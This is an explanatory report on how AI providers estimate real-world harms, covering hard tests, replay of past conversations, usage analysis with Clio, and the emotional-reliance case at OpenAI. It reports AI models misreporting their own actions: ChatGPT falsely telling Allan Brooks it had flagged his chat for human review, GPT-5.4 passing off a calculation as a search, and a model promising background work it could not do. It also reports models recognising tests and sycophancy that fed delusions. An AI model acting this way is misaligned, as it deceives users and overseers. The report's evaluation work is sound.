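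### Why scores on hard tests are not failure rates

Providers often make their tests difficult. If a model already passes 99.9% of ordinary questions, adding more of them will reveal little about whether the next version is better. OpenAI therefore builds many of its test sets from real conversations that its existing models handled badly.

Most of OpenAI's everyday safety tests for GPT-6 Astra were of this kind. One set contains conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Another covers users under 18, in areas such as eating disorders, gore and dangerous challenges. A third uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error to check whether the new model repeats it. The company warns that the failure rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

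Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the difference in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared the results of these hard tests with how often an AI grader flagged ChatGPT's replies in real conversations after release. The table shows what happened when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

| Type of failure | Failures on the hard test | Flagged replies per 100,000 in real use |
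|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1% → 7.2% | 5.6 → 5.5 |
| Help with violent crime | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.1 → 2.0 |

GPT-5.1 failed 7.2% of the hard self-harm tests, but the grader flagged only 5.5 of every 100,000 real replies for the same fault. The test failure rate is about 1,300 times the flagged rate, so it would be badly wrong as an estimate of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers about self-harm in real use. The flagged rate is still not negligible, since it comes to 55,000 in a billion replies.

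No single conversion factor would turn test results into real-world failure rates, because the ratio between them varies by category. For violent crime, test results worsened while the failure rate in real use fell. For extremism, successive models kept a perfect test score while the failure rate in real use rose, reaching 4.6 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, a provider would need about 65,000 randomly chosen replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare.

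Hard tests can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail in 100 of the same million conversations, and 40 of those conversations are ones where both fail. If the provider builds a test from the first model's 100 failures, the first model will score 0% and the second 60%, although the two are equally safe in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its adversarial tests, where it expects older models to do worse on attacks designed to beat those models.

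Hard tests are still the practical way to examine very rare, very dangerous situations, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, which a random sample of conversations might never contain. But the provider can't use them to estimate how many people will be harmed.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose estimating real failure rates by replaying old conversations with the new model. Their method has five steps:

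1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that as the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

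Replaying conversations is particularly useful when an assistant's uses cannot be listed. If one conversation in 10,000 is about training a parrot, about one in 10,000 of the replayed conversations will be too, even if no assessor thought of that use. The provider therefore doesn't have to guess what people will ask, though it still has to recognise bad replies.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 20 categories of misbehaviour. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later observed, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least that factor and hard-test results were available, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while the hard tests did so seven times, about as often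 as guessing would.

The researchers also compared replay with a baseline forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate really changed, which are the ones a provider most needs to know about. The team had improved its method after GPT-5.4 came out, but it finalized these forecasts before looking at the results.

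Some forecast errors were large. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and it did so 21 times as often as forecast. Replies that encourage emotional reliance were forecast at 10.6 per 100,000, a slight improvement on the previous model, but the actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

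Replay might have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update, which was common enough that it would have been easy to find in a random sample, but only if someone had looked for it. None of the 20 categories covers sycophancy in general, although one covers replies that reinforce delusional beliefs. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success, and that was in hindsight. If it had been run before GPT-5.1 came out, it would have found the calculator trick.

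Replay also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about half as many seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission. But its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness barely changed the comparison, which is reassuring, though written reasoning may not reveal every case.

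People outside the company can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An outside assessor could use these forecasts to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to check a claim that some rate had fallen by a third.

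OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, but such a failure could still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The company therefore still uses adversarial tests and hard question sets for the most serious risks.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, replay depends on past conversations, so it cannot cover a first release or a new feature. Even for familiar uses, the messages come from people who were talking to the previous model. OpenAI replays only one reply at a time because it found no meaningful gain from replaying more in its early experiments. The method can therefore show that a new model is warmer towards a lonely user late at night, but not whether that user will still be talking to it hours later.

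## Finding out what people use the assistant for

A provider that replays old conversations will test uses that nobody listed, but it won't learn what those uses are. To add them to its risk record, it needs evidence of what people do with the assistant after release.

### Eight sources of evidence

The delays in this table are rough estimates of the time between the start of a new use and when an assessor could learn of it.

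| Source | Delay | Whom it over-represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of conversations | Days to weeks | Heavy users | Effects on the user's life, and chats the provider may not analyse |
| Surveys and interviews | Months | People willing to answer | Uses that people hide or that nobody asks about |
| Public forums | Hours to weeks | Enthusiasts and people with a striking story | Dull uses and private people |
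| Messages to the company | Days to months | People who realise something went wrong | People who are still caught up in it |
| Donated transcripts | Months to a year | People harmed badly enough to volunteer | How common the problem is |
| Journalism | Weeks to months | Dramatic cases | Slow or ordinary harm |
| Incident databases | Weeks to months | Cases the press has covered | Cases nobody reported |
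| Court filings | Months to years | Severe injuries and people with lawyers | Harm that nobody sues over |

Even a single complaint can reveal a hazard worth testing for, and it can arrive early. In March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, a woman told the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had advised her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the agency received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. Seven complaints are too few to show how common the problem was.

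Counts of published cases are no better as estimates. Fortune (October 2025) cited researchers who had found at least 17 reports of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and noted that the true number was hard to know. Incident databases draw largely on news reports, so entries may rise only because more journalists are interested.

Court filings can contain whole conversations, but they take a long time to appear. Michael Lines, who sued in July 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania that nearly killed him. He needed six months before he was ready to read his own logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). A plaintiff's lawyers also choose the passages that help their case, so an assessor should ask for the rest of the conversation.

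Researchers can study complete transcripts sooner if people donate them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people, an average of about 20,600 each. Many of them came from a support group for users harmed by chatbots. The team developed 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used an AI model to apply them. The model's labels matched the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

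More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such details help a provider write realistic tests. But everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the study had no comparison group of people who had talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, so the figures can't show how many users are affected or whether the sycophancy caused the delusions.

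Surveys can reach people who are doing fine. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, describes the replies, which came from 159 countries in 70 languages. Open questions on that scale can reveal uses that a questionnaire would leave out, but they will miss people who stopped using Claude after a bad experience and uses that people are ashamed to mention.

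A survey can also cover users' lives outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. A provider that looked only for heavy users would therefore probably miss some people who were struggling and worry about others who were fine. The study found associations, so poor wellbeing may also change how people use AI.

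### What Allan Brooks's transcripts revealed

A provider can receive good evidence and fail to use it, as OpenAI did when Allan Brooks reported his own case. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT had persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that they ran to more than a million words.

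When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. A few hours later it claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

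A less sceptical user would have believed that the company had the report and stopped there. A provider that relies on user reports therefore has to test whether the assistant tells people truthfully how to make one.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, but received a general message about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. A third attempt went no better. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate every complaint, but it can require support staff to pass on any message that mentions serious psychological harm.

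Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on part of the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique (*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was using such tools on live conversations at the time, so the flags don't prove that the company ignored a warning. The results show that software could have found the pattern without anyone reading a million words. To use the classifiers for monitoring, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag harmless chats, such as one where ChatGPT agrees with a pupil whose sums are all correct. A high rate of flags that lasts for days in one account would probably be stronger evidence of a problem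 than any single flag.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Brooks's case came to light because he complained and then went to a journalist. To find uses nobody complains about, a provider has to look at the conversations themselves. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in detail in *Clio* (2024). The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, according to a note added to the web page that introduced it (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

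Clio has four main steps:

1. **Extract features.** Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. **Cluster.** A model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then chooses a number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
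3. **Describe.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. **Arrange in a hierarchy.** Claude sorts thousands of small clusters into broader ones, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

For example, one user in a public collection of conversations wanted a caption for a video about small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster about social media content, which was in turn part of one about digital marketing. Nobody had to think of "captions" beforehand, which is Clio's main advantage for an assessor whose list of uses is incomplete.

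The process is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 to process. At that price, a billion would cost about $490,000.

Clio protects privacy at four points. Claude is told to leave personal details out of the first summaries, and the system drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The same instruction applies when Claude describes the clusters, and a final check removes any description that still contains personal details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

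To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, each with a known topic. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right. The lower figure matters more to an assessor, who cares most about harmful topics, although Tamkin and colleagues think the artificial conversations in that set were of poorer quality.

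People also compared 200 of Claude's summaries with the real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left some out. Claude usually kept the more harmful request in these cases, which reduces the problem. But if a student's chat begins with *Hamlet* and ends in despair, the summary could still leave out the despair, because the student may not have requested anything harmful.

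### What Clio has found

Clio's first large study covered a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts between 17 and 24 October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education made up 6–10% each. The thousands of smaller clusters included conversations in which people interpreted their dreams, modelled traffic flow or had Claude run their *Dungeons & Dragons* games. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for elderly people.

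Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio. They ran it after the company launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, because they knew they couldn't predict every way the feature might go wrong. In another run, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but together they revealed a spam operation. Using Clio, staff also found that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and often missing translations of sexual material.

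In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design studies for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent. In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed.

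The Stanford result would matter a great deal to an assessor who had assumed that people make important decisions themselves. But it depends on Claude's judgement of what is consequential, and the 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. For example, if Claude were asked about users' attitudes to running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise.

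The same thing happens with harms. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, and its descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to treat the size of these clusters as a measure of how common a harm is. The company removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

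Clio is also poor at finding rare uses. A use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. If the privacy rules required, say, 50 accounts per cluster, those ten conversations would disappear or end up in a broader cluster. The same rules remove the types of use seen only once, which the provider needs for a Good–Turing estimate. The provider would have to count these before applying the minimum cluster size, without showing analysts what they were.

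### Equivalents at other companies

OpenAI has published two methods that each do part of what Clio does. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each sampled conversation, removed personal details with software and had a small version of GPT-5 assign the message to a category. The model could see up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. No researcher read the messages. Because the categories are fixed, a new use will probably be put under "Other" or in the closest existing category.

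The second method looks for unknown failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes AI judges that search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it, and group the problems they find. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for the model in these conversations. In one case, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. In another, it kept saying it would finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

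This method is weakest for users who are happy with what is harming them. Someone who believes he has made a world-changing discovery may be in an excellent mood for weeks. OpenAI would also need to search for other signs, such as long runs of agreement.

Tamkin and colleagues cite a smaller study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identified 25 broad categories of use in 80,000 conversations.

### Why two rankings disagreed

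In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Later that year, Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games and role-play.

Zao-Sanders collected and labelled material from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues considered unrepresentative. They were right that it couldn't show each use's share of all activity, because people are far more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that translated an email. The two figures also measure different things, so they could differ greatly even if neither study had any errors.

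Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant in a week. Each has ten ordinary conversations of five messages. A hundred of them also have one 20-message conversation about a relationship. Ten of those hundred later write a forum post about it, while ten other posts describe ordinary uses.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Share about relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 10 / 20 | 50% |
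| Users | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Messages | 2,000 / 52,000 | 3.8% |
| Conversations | 100 / 10,100 | 1.0% |

If the ten ordinary posts were about ten different topics, relationships would easily be the most common topic in the forum but would look like a minor use in the provider's data.

Real figures show a similar spread. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship, as well as Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support, advice or companionship. These numbers can't be compared exactly because the questions, products and periods differ, but they don't contradict each other, since many people can use an assistant this way occasionally while spending most of their messages on other things.

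An assessor should choose the count that fits the question. The number of users shows how many people could be harmed, and the number of messages helps to estimate how many replies could go wrong. Forum posts help an assessor notice that a use exists, so a provider that had dismissed the *Harvard Business Review* ranking because of the 1.9% figure would have missed a useful warning.

The 1.9% may also be too low. Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who weren't logged in and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training. People may well delete chats about their personal troubles. The classifier could also have put some emotional conversations in another category, such as health and self-care. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the exclusions and any misclassification make.

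The days sampled also affect the results. 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's hourly usage data, reports that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Clio's first study covered eight days in October, so it would have missed that peak.

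Even a perfect count of how often people use an assistant for each task wouldn't measure how important the tasks are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of those with Claude and 48.1% of those with its coding tool. Anthropic estimated that researchers spent 27.6% of their time on data analysis. But scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A provider that tested only the most frequent research use could fail to notice that its assistant suggests bad research ideas, and one bad idea could waste a year of someone's work.

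### What the EU's Code asks providers to monitor

Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice requires signatories to keep monitoring their most capable models after release. They have to consider the following methods, though they need not use all of them:

- collecting feedback from users
- offering reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- providing incident report forms
- paying rewards to people who find faults
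- setting up community-run evaluations and public leaderboards
- talking regularly with people affected by the model
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- supporting scientific studies with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers
- analysing logs and metadata in ways that protect privacy
- collecting information about breaches of the rules of use and any incidents that result
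- monitoring relevant aspects of the model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning

Most of these methods depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Log analysis is the main exception, so a provider that left it out could use many of the other methods and still miss a harm that its users enjoyed or didn't recognise. The measure also supports the assessment of systemic risk, so a provider that had excluded emotional reliance from that assessment would have no clear duty under the measure to look for lonely users.

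### The privacy objection

People tell an assistant things they haven't told their doctor or spouse, and many would be upset to learn that a company was analysing those conversations. Removing names addresses only part of this objection. Software still has to process the original text, and a summary can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. For instance, Clio can compare usage across languages, so it could show that speakers of one language ask unusually often about avoiding tax.

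Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations, which are more intrusive. For these, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that nobody loses an account because of a cluster alone. Users still have to trust the company to keep the two purposes separate, and its terms can change after they have confided in it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that from September 2025 Anthropic could use people's chats for training unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in. The company may still process some of a person's content after they opt out.

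Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results of its 2026 pilot. It gave them the cluster descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They identified no users, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that publishing the clusters was safe, but the test didn't cover what Anthropic's own staff can see, because the specialists worked only with the data meant for release.

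A provider that did no monitoring would learn about harm mainly from angry users, journalists and courts, after people had been hurt. That seems worse than automated analysis with strict limits. But the objection is a good reason to let analysts see only grouped data by default, to require a specific safety reason before anyone traces an account, and to tell users plainly about both the analysis and the tracing.

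Stronger privacy also gives the provider less complete evidence. Anthropic's pilot included no business customers, so it can't show how people use Claude through a business account at, say, a bank or university. If the people with the most sensitive problems are the most likely to opt out or delete their chats, the remaining data will make the assistant look safer than it is. Voluntary interviews with those groups could fill part of the gap without overriding their choice.

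### What outsiders can see

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a company decides to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more likely to publish findings that make them look good, including on users' mental health. Even accurate findings can mislead, because the company chooses the question, the period and the unit of counting. For example, 1% of conversations sounds much less worrying than 10% of users, though both could describe the same data.

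Researchers can instead study WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used for replay. According to OpenAI, its million conversations came from people who got free access to older models. Anyone can read them and check a classifier's labels. But people who agree to publication are less likely to discuss a breakdown, and when Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests to write instructions for an image generator. Some questions that worked well on WildChat in Anthropic's pilot later produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

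The pilot gave outsiders much better data, and the contracts let them publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. However, it had chosen groups it already knew and trusted, it ran the analyses itself, and it made the final decision about which data to share. The researchers never saw a conversation, so they couldn't check whether Claude had classified it correctly. Anthropic has published the aggregate results but hasn't yet decided how far to expand the programme, which it found slow and expensive.

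An outside assessor can still ask a provider for details that don't expose any user: the dates of the sample, the people and conversations it left out, the exact questions put to the classifier, and the results counted by user as well as by message. If the provider reports only one of those counts, the assessor should ask for the other before deciding that a use is rare.

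## Assessing a newly discovered use: the assistant as emotional confidant

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the assistant. Some of its employees had foreseen this problem before ChatGPT existed, but the company had never studied it when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and made testing for it a standard part of its safety work only three years later.

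### Early signs

In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's language model to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings, as Khaleej Times reports. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

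Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Then ChatGPT came out, and people no longer needed a companion app to confide in the model. Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

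The next sign came from early testers of a voice mode that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024. During the live broadcast, it sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that the company cut the sound. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* quotes a similar remark, "This is our last day together". Such remarks seemed harmless to the company, but it promised to study emotional reliance further. It thought lonely people might benefit and healthy relationships might suffer.

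None of this could have stopped the release. OpenAI's rules at the time set launch thresholds for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and models acting on their own. The rules did not score emotional reliance or set a threshold for it. Persuasion was the closest category, but OpenAI measured it by whether the model changed people's political opinions, so a model could score low even if users came to rely on it emotionally.

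### The studies of March 2025

That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and the MIT Media Lab began two studies, one of how people were already using ChatGPT and the other an experiment. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises both.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers screened for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If any of these flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked it for details, such as whether the assistant had called the user "sweetie". The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as those among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on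 at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

Most conversations had little emotional content, even among heavy users. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months, and most of them set off a typical classifier for emotional content in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The classifier fired regularly for the top tenth, and for a few people it fired in more than half of their conversations. Most people's rates stayed flat or fell over time, but a small group's rose, which an average across all users would have hidden.

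In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

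| Comparison | Result | Did chance decide who was in which group? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Voice users were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use | Yes |
| Personal topics against free choice | People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent | Yes |
| More daily use against less | Heavier users were lonelier, saw people less, were more dependent and had more problematic use | No |

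On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The result for heavy use attracted the most attention but is the hardest to interpret, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't rule out other causes. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

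The two studies' findings on voice also seem to conflict. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. In the trial, text chats had more emotional content. One possible explanation is that people who want to confide choose voice when they can. An assessor with only the usage data might have attributed the difference to voice itself rather than to the people who choose it.

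Neither study provides much evidence about the most serious cases. Trial participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. None of the four questionnaires covered delusions. All participants were adults in the United States, and more than 60% of those recruited did not finish, so those who did may have been unusual.

That same month, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from very different users, who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

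The emails described extreme experiences but didn't show how common they were. The studies had numbers, but they covered people who mostly chatted for a few minutes a day. Together, they were good reason to search real conversations for distress straight away. OpenAI combined the evidence only after the sycophantic update in April and further reports from users. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died.

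### OpenAI's five steps

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI updated the model on 3 October, and on 27 October it published its figures and the five-step process it had followed. That process would suit almost any newly discovered use.

1. **Define the problem.** OpenAI wrote guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation: those about suicide and self-harm, those with signs of psychosis or mania, and those with signs of emotional reliance. It did not count every friendly chat as reliance. The guide looks for exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.
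2. **Measure it.** The company estimated how often each kind of conversation occurs and built a hard test for each.
3. **Validate the definitions.** More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work.
4. **Reduce the risk.** OpenAI trained the model again, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, points out that people can surprise and challenge them in ways it can't, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.
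5. **Measure again.** The company repeated the tests, checked live conversations and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o.

| | Emotional reliance | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with signs | 0.15% | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.07% |
| Messages with signs | 0.03% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 0.01% |
| Score on the hard test, August to October | 50% → 97% | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% |
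| Drop in undesired replies in live use | about 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Drop compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 42% | 52% | 39% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The percentages for users and messages also allow a rough estimate of how many such messages these people sent. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages each per week in July 2025. If that still held in October, each person with signs of attachment sent an average of about five messages a week showing it (0.03% / 0.15% × 26). That average could come from a million people who each had one bad evening, or from a smaller number who talked to ChatGPT every night and many others who mentioned their attachment once. A provider would want to know which, because a break reminder might be enough for the first group but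 not for people who come back every night.

### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI defined emotional reliance, wrote the rules for a good reply, trained the model to follow them and then used language models to grade the replies. According to OpenAI, the test checks whether a reply breaks the company's policy. The rise in score from 0.507 to 0.976 is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT learned the policy, but the test doesn't measure whether users became less attached to ChatGPT or contacted friends.

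The clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers, whereas the share of bad replies on the automatic test fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the automatic test compared two versions of GPT-5 and the clinicians compared GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the more flattering model, so one would expect the drop from GPT-4o to be larger. The clinicians' figure is safer to plan with, since it doesn't depend on a language model's grading.

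The clinicians did not always agree with each other either. Two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies. If each rejects half of all replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. If each rejects only a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI described the agreement as "fair". An assessor should ask for kappa, because 74% can mean moderate agreement or very little once chance is taken into account.

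Rare conditions are also hard to count. Let m be the share of users a classifier flags, s the share of affected people it catches, and f the share of unaffected people it flags by mistake. The true share p is then:

**p = (m − f) / (s − f)**

The table applies this to OpenAI's 0.15%, assuming that the classifier catches 80% of affected people. The error rates are invented.

| Unaffected people flagged by mistake | True share of users | People among 800 million |
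|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 500,000 |

A classifier that wrongly flags one unaffected person in 1,000 would therefore make the problem look more than twice as big as it is. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably, but published no margins of error.

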